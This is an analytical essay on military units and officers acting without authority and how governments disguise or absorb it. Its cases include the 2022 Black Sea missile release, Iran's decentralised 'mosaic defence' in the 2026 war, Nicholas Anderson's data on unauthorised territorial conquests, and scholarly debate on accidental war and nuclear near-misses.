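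They also disagree about the missiles. The American officials described one missile that did not launch properly. The BBC's sources described two, the first of which launched but missed. TWZ suggests that the second, which fell from the wing, could be the "malfunction" in the earlier accounts. Bagwell raised another possibility, that the pilot realised his mistake and deliberately broke his radar lock so that the first missile would not home on the Rivet Joint. The pilot might then have dumped the second missile to make a technical fault more believable. This would explain why he released another missile after his colleague had sworn at him, and the colleague may then have saved the British crew. But this is speculation, and two old, badly maintained missiles could also have failed one after the other.

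The pilot very likely meant to fire, since both sets of sources agree on this and the leaked document is consistent with it. The exact phrase is much less certain.

The New York Times compared the incident to the Soviet destruction of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, which killed 269 people. The resemblance is limited, because the 1983 pilot had permission from the ground, and the mistake was about what kind of aircraft he was chasing.

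### Why a malfunction suited both governments

By blaming a malfunction, Moscow avoided the embarrassment of admitting that a Russian pilot had attacked a NATO member's aircraft without provocation and that his superiors could not control him. The explanation also gave Britain less reason to demand that Russia punish someone.

The British government had a stronger motive than embarrassment for keeping quiet about the pilot's intent. If Wallace had announced that a Russian pilot had tried to kill up to 30 British servicemen and women, he would have faced demands to respond, and Britain could have asked its NATO allies to treat the shot as an armed attack. Ministers might then have found it hard to back down. Earlier that week Wallace had been in Washington for urgent talks on Ukraine that covered the threat of a nuclear attack, according to BBC News' *Russian jet released missile near RAF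 aircraft over Black Sea* (2022). He would also have had to explain how he knew what the pilot had intended, which would have shown Russia how well the RAF could listen in on its fighter pilots.

The intercepted conversation probably made it easier for the British government to stay calm. If the BBC's sources are right, Britain had a recording of one Russian pilot swearing at another for firing, which was good evidence that the Kremlin had not ordered an attack. Kennedy's advisers in 1962 could not know that Soviet generals in Cuba had shot down a U-2 against orders, so they took the shot as a message from Moscow.

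So the malfunction story may have been sensible in October 2022, even if it was untrue. But a government that publicly blames a faulty aircraft can hardly insist publicly that the other side retrain its controllers or discipline its pilots.

### Counting incidents that governments play down

Britain did not hide the encounter completely, and might have struggled to do so. The Aviationist's *Russian Su-27 ‘Released Missile’ Near RAF Rivet Joint Aircraft Over Black Sea* (2022) shows that the patrols had resumed with fighter escorts by 18 October, two days before Wallace spoke, and that anyone could follow the flight on a public tracking website. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Russia fires missile near British aircraft over Black Sea*, a defence news site had already reported the escort that week.

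The two governments hid the cause, and the public record described an equipment failure. Without the leak and the anonymous officials' accounts, a historian counting unauthorised actions would have left this incident out. The usual definition of accidental escalation covers both malfunctions and misunderstood orders, but repairing equipment can prevent only malfunctions.

Cases like this also distort estimates of how dangerous unauthorised shots are. Suppose pilots fire without authority ten times and hit twice. Both hits become public, because governments can rarely conceal a destroyed aircraft, but perhaps only two of the eight misses do. A historian who knew of only those four shots would underestimate how often pilots fire without authority, and would put the hit rate at one half instead of one fifth.

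Nobody knows what share of near misses becomes public. The 2022 case did partly because the target was an aircraft built to record radio conversations and partly because an airman leaked documents, and few near misses are likely to involve either. Governments' reasons for secrecy don't by themselves show that many more incidents are hidden, because governments also have reasons to publicise an opponent's recklessness, as Britain has done since.

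### Escorts and closer passes

Since October 2022, Typhoon fighters armed with air-to-air missiles have accompanied many of the RAF's Rivet Joint flights over the Black Sea. Wallace told the Russians about the escorts beforehand, "so there were no surprises". An escort gives a Russian pilot a strong reason to think before firing, but it also adds more armed pilots who could misunderstand an order.

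Escorts have not kept Russian fighters away. On 30 December 2022 they came within 30 metres of a Rivet Joint escorted by two Typhoons. The Americans have instead reduced the risk by keeping their aircraft farther from Crimea (about 46 miles by early 2023, although international airspace begins at 12) and by using drones for most of their known patrols over the Black Sea. In March 2023 a Russian Su-27 struck one of these drones and brought it down. The pilot received a medal, which is unlikely to have encouraged other pilots to be careful.

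In April 2026 Russian fighters again flew dangerously close to a British Rivet Joint. An Su-35 came near enough to trigger the British plane's emergency systems and disable its autopilot, and an Su-27 passed in front of it six times, once within six metres of its nose. Britain protested to the Russian embassy. In May the UK Ministry of Defence's press release *RAF aircraft dangerously intercepted by Russian jets over Black Sea* described the encounters as Russia's most dangerous treatment of these aircraft since 2022, when it said a Russian plane had "fired a missile", with no mention of a malfunction.

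A press officer may have chosen the word "fired" without much thought, and it is not a formal retraction. But the release quoted the defence secretary, John Healey, who had been the opposition's defence spokesman in 2022. Wallace had spoken to him at length the day before the original statement, so Healey would have known how carefully Wallace had said "released". The patrols were still going on at the end of November 2026, when RIA Novosti's *Британский самолет-разведчик ведет патрулирование над Черным морем* (2026) reported another Rivet Joint over the Black Sea.

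## Iran, 2026: units fighting on instructions issued in advance

In the first days of the 2026 Iran war, according to Iran's foreign minister, Iranian military units had lost touch with the government and were fighting on instructions they had received beforehand. The Russian pilot over the Black Sea, by contrast, could have asked his controller to explain a confusing order.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva. *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the foreign minister of Oman, which was mediating, thought a nuclear deal was "within our reach". The strikes killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, along with the defence minister, the head of the Revolutionary Guards and other senior commanders. Iran fired back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf states,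 where it also hit energy plants and other civilian sites.

On 1 March drones attacked Duqm, a port in Oman. One hit housing for foreign workers and injured one of them, and debris from another fell near fuel tanks, according to The Jerusalem Post. When Al Jazeera asked Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, about such attacks that day, he said, "What happened in Oman was not our choice." *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Arab Times, quotes him as saying that the units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance. He also said that the government had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets. If that warning reached the units, they weren't completely isolated, but it may have got no further than a headquarters.

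Oman had agreed in 2019 to let American forces use the port at Duqm, so a commander with general instructions to hit places the Americans used could have chosen it as a target without thinking he was disobeying anyone. Ministers valued Oman as a mediator, but a drone unit on the coast had little reason to think about that.

### What mosaic defence delegates

On the day of the interview, Araghchi also boasted about the system he was blaming, writing in a post reproduced by To Vima that "Decentralized Mosaic Defense enables us to decide when—and how—war will end."

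Mosaic defence is a doctrine of the Revolutionary Guards, which protect Iran's clerical system and are separate from the regular army. The Guards developed it in the mid-2000s, after the American invasion of Iraq, according to The National (2026). Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led them from 2007 to 2019, reorganised their command to fit it. Each of Iran's 31 provinces has its own Guards headquarters and chain of command, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, adds that each provincial command has its own intelligence service, supplies, and stocks of missiles and drones. Each command also has authority to act on general instructions without waiting for orders from Tehran.

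The Guards also planned for their commanders' deaths. Iranian sources cited in 55NDA's *Iran's Mosaic Defence and Distributed Command Architecture* describe "successor ladders", which set out in advance who takes over when a commander dies.

Iran's leaders delegated far more in advance than the French cabinet did with the buffer zone of 1914, when it handed over one decision on one condition. They had good reasons, since they expected to fight enemies who could find and kill them. An enemy also has less to gain from killing the leaders if it knows that the missile attacks will continue without them, though this did not deter Iran's enemies in February 2026.

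The doctrine may not have worked properly until 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) argues that Israeli strikes on Iranian commanders in the 12-Day War of 2025 exposed weak command and control, and that Iran put mosaic defence into effect only in the next war. By mid-March 2026 it seemed to be working as intended. After Israel killed Ali Larijani, Iran's top security official, the scholar Kamran Matin said in DW's *Iran war* (2026) that the death would have no immediate effect on military operations, because commanders in about 30 centres had some autonomy.

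It is less clear that the doctrine covered attacks on other countries. Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist quoted by RFE/RL, says the Guards designed it to help provincial forces resist an invading army. A provincial commander needs freedom to ambush a tank column in his province, but has much less need for freedom to bombard Dubai. Nobody outside Iran has published the instructions that would show whether commanders had that freedom.

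### Why stopping is harder than starting

CAPSS reports that analysts compare mosaic defence to the German army's *Auftragstaktik*, which works only if subordinates can tell what their superior would want. Khamenei died on 28 February, so Iranian commanders who knew his wishes perfectly could still act against the wishes of the men who replaced him.

Captain Savitsky, out of contact in his submarine in 1962, had to guess what Moscow's silence meant. Under mosaic defence, a unit that loses contact knows that it should keep fighting. But it will then keep firing, much as a pre-programmed machine would, even if its leaders are alive and want to spare a neighbour but cannot contact the unit. And a commander who expects the enemy to kill his leaders and jam his radios has good reason to distrust an unexpected message telling him to stop.

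The number of commands makes this worse. Suppose the government orders all 31 to cease fire, and each independently has a 90% chance of receiving the order and obeying it within a day. On average, about three would still be firing the next day. The chance that all of them had stopped would be about 4%. With 99% reliability, it would be about 73%. Many provinces probably had nothing that could reach the Gulf states, so these figures overstate the danger to those states, but a single battery can break a truce.

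In Feaver's terms, mosaic defence strongly favours "always". Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) describes a military acting on authority delegated beforehand "with no one capable of recalling it". Events a week into the war suggest that some people could have recalled that authority but did not want to.

### The apology of 7 March

Khamenei's powers had passed to a council of three: President Masoud Pezeshkian, the judiciary chief Gholam Hossein Mohseni-Ejei, and a senior cleric. On 7 March Pezeshkian apologised on television to the neighbours Iran had attacked. He blamed the attacks on the chaos after the deaths of senior commanders, when the armed forces "were leaderless and had to act independently", in the translation in MIA's *Iranian president apologizes for strikes on neighbouring countries* (2026). He said the council had decided the day before to stop the attacks.

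Reports differ on the exception that Iran's president made. The Associated Press's *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) quotes him as saying that the forces should not fire at neighbours "unless we are attacked by those countries". Azmi (2026), in *Why did Iran's president apologise?*, reports that the exception applied if attacks on Iran came from neighbours' territory. The Associated Press version would have spared the Gulf states, whose own forces were not attacking Iran. Azmi's version would have protected them much less, because American forces were using bases in the region.

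Other leaders immediately chose the version that allowed the firing to continue. The armed forces' joint command, the Khatam al-Anbiya headquarters, announced that American and Israeli bases in the region would remain targets, Gulf News reported. Mohseni-Ejei, who sat on the same council as Pezeshkian, wrote that "intense attacks on these targets will continue". *Iran sends conflicting signals on war* (Gambrell, Mednick and Magdy, 2026) also quotes Larijani, who was still alive at the time, insisting that Iran's leaders had "no disagreements with one another".

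Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) said they intercepted missiles that afternoon, and more strikes followed on Sunday. The Associated Press took the attacks as a sign that the political leadership did not fully command the armed forces. But some of the strikes it listed came hours before the speech, so they show disobedience only if the council had already sent its order.

Even the later strikes are poor evidence that units ignored instructions. In statements carried on the news on 7 March, the president told units to stop and the joint command told them, in effect, to carry on. A battery commander who heard both could reasonably have obeyed the joint command.

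Mothership (2026), citing Reuters, says that Pezeshkian's apology had angered many of the Guards' senior commanders and that he left it out when he posted his statement online. The next day he withdrew his remarks about halting the strikes, according to The New Arab's *Iran's Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* (2026).

As president, Pezeshkian had never commanded the Guards, who had answered only to Khamenei. His position resembled that of Japan's prime minister in 1931, who had no constitutional authority over the Kwantung Army. The Guards' refusal to follow him therefore does not show that their own chain of command had broken. Somebody else could still have controlled the missile force quite well, even though the president controlled very little.

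### Three explanations in two weeks

Araghchi soon changed his account. In an early March interview with NBC, reported by The Jerusalem Post, he conceded there might have been "some collateral damages". By 15 March, according to The New Arab's *Iran's Araghchi denies attacks on Gulf civilian sites, offers investigation* (2026), he said Iran had struck only American bases, interests and military installations. He suggested that the United States might have carried out some of the other attacks with "Lucas", a drone that resembles Iran's Shahed, and offered the Gulf states a joint investigation.

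These explanations are hard to reconcile. If isolated units had been choosing their own targets, Araghchi could hardly have known that none of them had chosen a civilian one. He also said that after an attack on an Iranian bank, Iran had targeted branches of Citibank in Bahrain and the UAE. "If they target our bank, we target an American bank," he said. A bank is a civilian target, and he was describing a policy of matching each attack with a similar one. A local commander could have heard about the attack on the Iranian bank and acted alone, but Araghchi presented the response as Iran's decision.

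Iranian officials made similar denials about Oman. The General Staff said it had not ordered a strike on Omani territory, and a military spokesman called a later attack on the port of Salalah "very suspicious". On 20 March Mojtaba Khamenei, who had succeeded his father as supreme leader, blamed Israel for the drone attacks there. Within three weeks, Iranian leaders had blamed attacks on Oman both on their own isolated units and on an enemy pretending to be them.

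The Gulf governments did not accept the first explanation from the start. The UAE summoned the Iranian ambassador and rejected "any justifications or excuses", according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Summons Iranian Ambassador and Delivers Note of Protest*. By 17 March the UAE had counted more than 2,000 Iranian drones and missiles. If the UAE had accepted that nobody in Tehran was responsible, Iran could have kept firing without diplomatic consequences.

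A government that claims to have lost control of its forces also weakens its position in negotiations. The other side wants a promise that the missiles will stop, and a minister who says he cannot stop them has little to offer.

### Fire after the ceasefire

The United States and Iran announced a two-week ceasefire on 7 April. It was unclear whether the Guards endorsed it, according to Rediff's *Iran Continues To Fire Missiles Against Israel, UAE* (2026). Arab News' *UAE, Kuwait face Iranian missile barrage hours after truce takes effect* (2026) reports that Kuwait, the UAE, Qatar, Jordan and Saudi Arabia came under attack the next morning.

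The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, attributed the continuing fire to Iran's loss of contact with troops in remote places. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will 'Stay Ready'* quotes him as saying Iran would be wise to "get the carrier pigeon to their troops out in remote locations". Washington Examiner's *Hegseth touts 'overwhelming victory' in Iran as military takes backseat during ceasefire* reports him as saying that Iran's decentralised structure made it harder to reach field commanders and that more attacks might follow.

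ACLED (2026), which collects data on political violence, says instead that the attacks on the Gulf states that morning were a response to the bombing of an oil refinery on Lavan, an Iranian island. The sequence of events fits ACLED's account better. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that incoming fire stopped for a time after the announcement and then started again. If isolated units had missed the news, the firing would probably have faded gradually as word reached them, without a general pause and a restart. Some of the missiles in the first hours may still have come from crews who had not heard the announcement.

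Hegseth had reasons to prefer his explanation, which let Washington keep a ceasefire it wanted and implied that American bombing had wrecked Iran's communications. The British government was similarly able to avoid a confrontation in 2022 by accepting that a Russian missile launch was a malfunction. The Guards undercut Hegseth's explanation by saying they were listening to Mojtaba Khamenei's orders.

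The ceasefire continued despite repeated breaches. The Signal's *Pentagon says Iran ceasefire 'not over'* (2026) reports that, by the count of General Dan Caine, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, Iran had fired at commercial ships nine times and attacked American forces more than ten times. He said all of these incidents fell below the threshold for restarting major combat operations.

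On 4 May, after President Donald Trump announced an operation to guide ships out through the Strait of Hormuz, American and Iranian forces exchanged fire and the UAE reported missile and drone attacks. A fire broke out at energy facilities in Fujairah, an Emirati port. Iranian accounts conflicted again:

| Date | Who | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | A military source on Iranian state television | Iran had no "pre-planned operation" against Fujairah, and American adventurism caused the fire |
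| 5 May | Pezeshkian, according to unnamed sources | The Guards struck the UAE without the government's knowledge, which was "completely irresponsible" |
| 6 May | The Khatam al-Anbiya headquarters | Iran's armed forces had carried out no operation against the UAE |

Iran International's *Iran says Fujairah attack a response to US 'adventurism'* (2026) gives the first account, and Bernama's *Iran Had No Role In Recent Operation Against UAE* (2026) gives the last. Iran International's *Pezeshkian brands IRGC escalation 'madness' as tensions rise in Tehran* (2026) reports Pezeshkian's supposed outburst. Iran International is a London-based broadcaster hostile to the Iranian government, so claims from its unnamed sources call for some caution. If its sources were right, the problem had changed since March, because Pezeshkian was now complaining about the Guards' leadership under Ahmad Vahidi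 rather than about provincial units that nobody could reach.

The UAE held Iran "fully responsible" for the strikes. The ceasefire survived what Bloomberg Government's *US-Iran Ceasefire Holds After Hormuz Clashes and UAE Strikes* (2026) called its worst flare-up. Doubt about who had ordered the strikes may have made restraint easier, though Caine's threshold suggests Washington would have tolerated attacks of this size anyway.

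A policy dispute damaged the truce more than stray units did. The two governments later signed a memorandum meant to return shipping through the strait to pre-war levels within 30 days. Argus Media reports that it collapsed by early July because they disagreed about who should control the strait. Iran began targeting ships, and the United States resumed strikes on Iranian military sites.

### From denial to open claims

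From June, Iran's forces openly claimed many of their attacks on the Gulf states. Press TV's *IRGC strikes 18 US military targets in two missile waves* (2026), from Iranian state media, describes coordinated operations by the Guards and the regular army against American bases in the region. If the coordination was not exaggerated, a headquarters must have been able to reach both forces. The Guards later claimed a strike on American supply facilities at Duqm, the port whose bombing in March had been described as "not our choice".

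Pezeshkian's position did not improve. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that state television, which hardliners controlled, cut off one of his speeches that summer seconds after he said the elder Khamenei had approved renewed talks with Washington.

The attacks were still going on in late November. Bahrain issued its first nationwide alert in months on 15 November (Vujanovic, 2026, *Bahrain intercepts Iranian attacks after first nationwide alert in months*). On 21 November the Guards said their aerospace force had hit American radars at two air bases in Bahrain in retaliation for American drones entering Iranian airspace. DeCamp (2026), in *Iran's IRGC Says It Targeted US Bases in Bahrain*, adds that Iran was also responding to a strike, which the United States had not acknowledged, on a radar on Hengam Island. Bahrain reported a fire at a civilian industrial plant. The same day, an Iranian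 deputy foreign minister said that a two-day plan to end hostilities and reopen the strait was still on the table (Xinhua, 2026, *Roundup*).

The Guards fired missiles on the same day the foreign ministry offered peace, but this does not by itself show another loss of control. Governments often fight and negotiate at the same time, and the Guards named their targets and gave their reasons.

### Was lost control an excuse?

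In Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles*, the journalist Mardo Soghom argues that the attacks were coordinated. On the first day of the war Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the UAE, and it attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours. Soghom thinks that confused units acting alone would have produced scattered launches. Iran had also threatened before the war to spread any conflict across the region. By 7 March the Guards had lost more commanders, so it would be strange if the government had regained control just as Pezeshkian promised restraint.

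The size of the first salvo shows that somebody had planned it, but not that anybody was in control on the day. Units following detailed instructions could have fired hundreds of missiles at once even after their leaders had died. Soghom's evidence is much stronger against Pezeshkian's claim that the forces had acted "on their own initiative". If Iran's leaders had approved a regional bombardment beforehand, they had chosen it, even if none of them was alive or reachable to give the final order.

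Araghchi's interview is weak evidence either way, because he would probably have said the same thing whether the forces had escaped control or he wanted to calm Oman without stopping the attacks. Pezeshkian's apology deserves more weight, because it lost him support among the people he most needed and Trump immediately called it a surrender. Pezeshkian probably did want the strikes on neighbours to stop.

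The most likely explanation combines parts of both readings. Tehran seems to have decided before the war to attack the Gulf states that hosted American forces. Local units may well have picked some of the targets in the first days, perhaps including Duqm. After 7 March, the firing continued mainly because powerful men wanted it to. By the summer, loss of control explained very little of the firing, except in the sense that the president did not control the Guards.

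The instructions would be the best evidence. If they listed Duqm or Dubai's airport as targets, Araghchi's "not our choice" was true only in the narrowest sense. If they named only American bases, local commanders had gone beyond them. The text might also show whether the planners had provided for an order to stop and, if so, how a unit was supposed to recognise a genuine one.

Launch records could test whether the problem was broken communications. If it was, provinces that had lost contact with Tehran should have kept firing after the council's order, while provinces still in contact stopped. If commanders were following a policy, firing should have risen and fallen in all the provinces together, as it seems to have done around the Lavan bombing. The joint investigation that Araghchi offered could have established from wreckage whose drones had hit Oman, but not who had told the crews to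 launch them. Intercepted messages might show who gave that instruction, especially any messages between Tehran and the provincial commands on 6 and 7 March.

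## How often unauthorised action happens, and how often it leads to war

The seven incidents were chosen because control failed or nearly failed, so they can't show how often it fails. Estimating that requires counting the occasions when control held as well. In *Inadvertent Expansion*, the political scientist Nicholas Anderson did this for great powers' acquisitions of territory. He found that people acting without authority began 55 of the 251 acquisitions between 1816 and 2014, or 22%.

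### Who gave the order

Anderson counts an acquisition only if a great power took foreign territory by coercion, intended to keep it, and succeeded. Somebody else also had to live there or claim it. These rules exclude purchases and temporary occupations. They include armed conquests and annexations, which relied mainly on diplomacy.

Anderson then coded an acquisition as intentional if the head of government or a senior minister had ordered or approved it in advance, and as inadvertent if a primary source, or at least two secondary sources, showed that none of them had. He could not classify another seven cases.

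This was slow work, because historians often write that "Russia" or "the British Empire" took a place without saying who decided to. Anderson suspects that he has missed some unauthorised cases, since leaders who lose control of their agents like to hide it. He may also have counted some authorised acts as unauthorised, because a government that wants to avoid a war may write letters disowning an officer it had quietly encouraged.

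Britain accounts for 20 of the 55 cases, France for 19 and Russia for seven. The United States appears only once, for Florida.

### Florida, 1818

In late 1817 American troops were fighting the Seminoles, Native Americans who had taken refuge in Spanish Florida and raided across the border. According to *Inadvertent Expansion*, the secretary of war, John C. Calhoun, told General Edmund Gaines that he could pursue the Seminoles into Florida but must report to Washington if they sheltered in a Spanish fort. General Andrew Jackson saw these orders and wrote to President James Monroe that the United States should seize all of East Florida. He said he would do it in sixty days if Monroe signalled his approval "through any channel".

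Monroe was ill and did not see the letter for a year. Meanwhile Calhoun had put Jackson in command, with orders to "adopt the necessary measures" to end the conflict, but had not repeated the limit he had set for Gaines. On 30 January 1818 Monroe asked Calhoun to tell Jackson not to attack any Spanish post. Apparently nobody sent the message, which would have taken about a month to get from Washington to Florida.

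Jackson took the Spanish fort at St Marks on 7 April and Pensacola, the capital of West Florida, on 24 May. He also executed two British subjects and sent the Spanish governor to Cuba. In July the cabinet met six times to decide how to respond. Calhoun expected a war with Spain. The secretary of state, John Quincy Adams, wanted to support Jackson because the general was too popular to disown and had shown that Spain could not defend Florida. Monroe decided to return Pensacola and hold two smaller posts for the time being. His administration announced that Jackson had acted "on his own responsibility" but out of patriotism. Spain agreed to cede Florida the following February.

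Anderson is right to call the conquest unauthorised, since Monroe had not approved it and had tried to forbid it. But Jackson may not have disobeyed an order. Calhoun thought the limits on Gaines obviously applied to Jackson as his successor, but Jackson's own orders did not mention them. Jackson's conduct was closer to MacArthur's in Korea than to Ishiwara's in Manchuria, and the dataset does not distinguish between these two kinds of case.

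Jackson later faced the problem as president. In 1836 his friend Sam Houston led American settlers who took Texas from Mexico and asked to join the United States. Jackson had wanted Texas for years, but he turned them down because he expected annexation to lead to war with Mexico.

### What the telegraph changed

Anderson checked whether each territory had a station on the global telegraph network when the great power took it. His figures work out as follows:

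| | Unauthorised | Authorised | Share unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No telegraph station | 45 | 75 | 38% |
| Telegraph station | 10 | 121 | 8% |

Some of this gap of 30 percentage points could be misleading. Telegraph lines spread over time and tended to reach nearby places first, so a territory with a station was also likely to be closer to the capital and to fall at a later date. To separate these influences, Anderson fitted an equation of this form:

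P(unauthorised) = a + b₁ × telegraph + b₂ × risk + controls

"Telegraph" is 1 if the territory had a station and 0 if not. The controls are the year, the distance from the capital, whether the acquisition was part of a wider war, whether it was an annexation or a conquest, and the great power's administrative capacity, form of government and strength. The estimate for b₁ is –0.234, which means that an acquisition with a telegraph station is about 23 percentage points less likely to be unauthorised than one without, if the two match on everything else in the equation. Anderson writes "23 percent less likely", which could mislead. Starting from 38%, a fall of 23 points leaves 15%, while a fall of 23 percent would leave 29%. The standard error is 0.074, so the data are compatible with an effect of about 9 to 38 points.

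The telegraph probably gave capitals more control, but this estimate may exaggerate the effect. Companies and governments tended to lay lines to places with ports, trade and working governments. An officer with a few hundred men could hardly conquer such a place on his own initiative, whether or not he could receive telegrams. Anderson's measure of risk captures some, but not all, of this difference.

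Ten unauthorised cases also occurred in places with a telegraph, so fast communication did not guarantee control. In Manchuria in 1931, ministers could reach the army within hours, but it ignored them. None of Anderson's measures of government explains the pattern either. Democracies lost control of their agents about as often as autocracies did, and states with capable bureaucracies about as often as those without.

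### Risk, and the seizures that governments gave back

Anderson calls an acquisition risky if the territory belonged to another great power, its ally or a regional power such as Mexico, lay next to a great power's border, or was covered by an agreement with a great power. People without authority began 9% of the risky acquisitions and 32% of the others. This gap shrinks from 23 to 14 percentage points with the controls, and is no longer statistically significant when Anderson adds a control for sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of the 55 unauthorised cases took place.

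The dataset includes only territory that governments kept, so it doesn't show that officers are careful when the stakes are high. Suppose officers seize 100 safe territories and 100 risky ones without orders, and their governments keep 80 of the safe ones and 20 of the risky ones. The dataset would then contain four times as many safe seizures as risky ones, even though the officers had been equally reckless. Anderson's own theory is that risk mainly affects what the government does afterwards. In 1881, for example, Russia gave the Ili region back to China because it feared a war, almost ten years after a Russian general had occupied the region without approval.

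Anderson left failed seizures out of the statistics because few appear in the historical record. His 22% is therefore the share of successful acquisitions that began without authority. It does not measure how often officers disobey, or how often governments leave them unpunished. It also excludes acts never meant to gain territory, like General Grechko's shot over Cuba.

The last unauthorised acquisition in the data is Manchuria, dated to 1932. Better communications have surely helped leaders control their forces since then, but the dataset has only four great-power acquisitions of any kind after 1945, three by China and one by Russia. Even if each had still had a 22% chance of being unauthorised, there would be a 37% chance that none of the four was.

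Smaller states provide more recent evidence. *Inadvertent Expansion* cites data collected by Dan Altman and Melissa Lee showing that soldiers may have acted without orders from civilians in about one in five attempts at conquest since 1950. In 1983, for instance, Nigerian troops under General Muhammadu Buhari seized islands in Lake Chad against the president's orders.

### Wars that nobody decided to fight

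Many scholars doubt that acts like these often cause wars between major powers. In *The problem with accidental war*, Quackenbush (2023) thinks history does not support the idea that a crisis can spiral into war without anyone deciding to fight. Theories of deterrence and bargaining often rely on this idea. The usual example is the First World War, which he says modern research traces to deliberate choices.

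The historian Marc Trachtenberg has long argued that the statesmen of 1914 understood that mobilisation meant war, and that their generals did not drag them into it. In a debate published by the diplomatic history forum H-Diplo | ISSF, he agrees that Germany fought a preventive war (one begun to avoid a worse war later) and finds similar thinking in Russia and France. Joseph Nye, in Project Syndicate (2014), disputes that Germany deliberately fought a preventive war. But he does not think the war was purely accidental either, because Austria chose to fight, even though it misjudged how long and how large the war would be.

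Another part of the theory is that an unauthorised shot could cause a war if the other side thought an attack was coming and struck first. The political scientist Dan Reiter questions this. In a 1995 article that Horowitz and colleagues cite, he found only three wars since 1816 that began with such pre-emption: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In Korea, China was responding to an advance that Washington had approved.

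Horowitz and colleagues add that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but "have not led to escalation". By their own definition, an accidental attack is an escalation, so they presumably mean that the other side did not respond with something worse. *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, attributes this to the restraint of leaders, who often look for ways out of a crisis. Its examples include Kennedy's decision not to retaliate for the downed U-2 and a drone attack by an Iranian-backed group that killed three American soldiers in January 2024 without starting a war between the United States and Iran. The drone attack was deliberate, so it is evidence of restraint but not of what happens after accidents.

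The sceptics seem to be right that there is no clear case of two great powers fighting a war that nobody chose. But that claim leaves out wars that officers started against their government's orders. Manchuria does not count as an accidental war because Ishiwara chose it, even though his prime minister had forbidden it.

CNAS also writes, too strongly, that history offers "few examples" of conflicts that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. About 30 of Anderson's 55 unauthorised acquisitions were armed conquests. Most of the victims, though not all, were too weak to endanger the conqueror. In 1882 and 1883 a French naval officer, Henri Rivière, claimed Tonkin, in what is now northern Vietnam, without orders from Paris. The government underestimated the chance that China would intervene and decided to keep the territory, which led to war with China. In 1995 Ecuadorian troops set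 up a perimeter in a disputed valley without their president's approval and helped start a war with Peru.

In a more recent, disputed case, Igor Girkin, a former Russian intelligence officer, led 52 armed volunteers into the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine in April 2014. The historian Mark Galeotti thinks he was acting against Moscow's orders. Girkin himself boasted that he had "pulled the trigger of this war", though he had an obvious motive to exaggerate his importance. The Russian government sent about 6,500 troops that August.

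In Tonkin, and perhaps in the Donbas, a subordinate acted and his government then chose to fight rather than back down. Historians can fairly describe such a war as deliberate, but the government might never have faced the choice if its subordinate had not acted.

### Are soldiers keener on war than statesmen?

The danger from unauthorised action also depends on what officers want to do when unsupervised. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser, 2004) found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start militarised conflicts than states under civilian control. This result, from the first statistical test of the question, contradicts the common view that soldiers are more cautious than politicians because they know what combat is like.

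Sechser suggests that American generals' caution may result from civilian oversight. Officers may have strong incentives to favour force, but they hold back when civilians can punish them for a failed military operation. If so, a general's caution in peacetime meetings is a poor guide to what he would do when out of contact with civilian leaders.

*Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (Kim 2016) offers another explanation for this kind of pattern. A country whose neighbours claim its territory needs a large army, and a large army is more able to take power. The same country is also more likely to fight. When Kim controls for territorial rivalries, military dictatorships are no more likely than civilian ones to start conflicts, and he finds that civilian dictators who rule personally are the most belligerent. This weakens Sechser's conclusion but does not refute it, because Kim compares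 two kinds of dictatorship, while Sechser compares states with and without civilian control.

Neither study measures unauthorised action, since a junta that attacks its neighbour has full authority to do so. The studies are relevant mainly because the principal-agent problem is worse if officers want to use force more than their governments do. The evidence on whether officers do is mixed. Kim cites research by Horowitz and Allan Stam on more than 2,500 leaders. It found that those who had served in the military without seeing combat were the most likely to start armed conflicts, so combat experience may matter more than military service itself.

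### Sagan's near-accidents

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks the absence of a nuclear accident has made people too confident. In *The Limits of Safety*, he used American military archives to show how often the handling of nuclear weapons and bombers had come close to disaster.

Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells one of his cases, from the Cuban missile crisis. Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had an Atlas missile ready for a test launch when American forces went on alert. The air force put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base, then launched the test missile over the Pacific on schedule. If Soviet observers had known about the warheads, they might have taken the launch for an attack. Nobody had disobeyed an order. As at Troisvierges in 1914, people carried out a plan after the situation had changed, but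 this time no one tried to stop them.

Sagan also doubts that extra safeguards always help. In *On the Brink*, his review in The American Scholar of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, he points out that each new precaution makes a system more complicated and its operators more confident. In August 2007 a B-52 bomber mistakenly carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. The pilots thought the warheads were conventional, and nobody had checked because everyone assumed that someone else would. Similarly, requiring two officers to agree before firing adds no protection if the second approves whatever the first has approved.

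Sagan shows that safeguards fail more often than officials admit, while Quackenbush and Reiter argue that governments rarely slide into war. Both could be true if leaders usually catch these failures before they lead to war. But leaders have little chance to show restraint if the first mistake causes a nuclear explosion.

### Why near misses are hard to count

Counting near misses and how many led to war would help test these views, but nobody has a reliable count. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* lists thirteen close calls of accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. Bennett treats the known cases as a lower bound, because much of the evidence is classified and the people involved usually have reasons to stay quiet. Some may never have realised how close they came. Both sides can have an incentive to play an incident down, as when the British and Russian governments both blamed a malfunction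 for the missile launch over the Black Sea.

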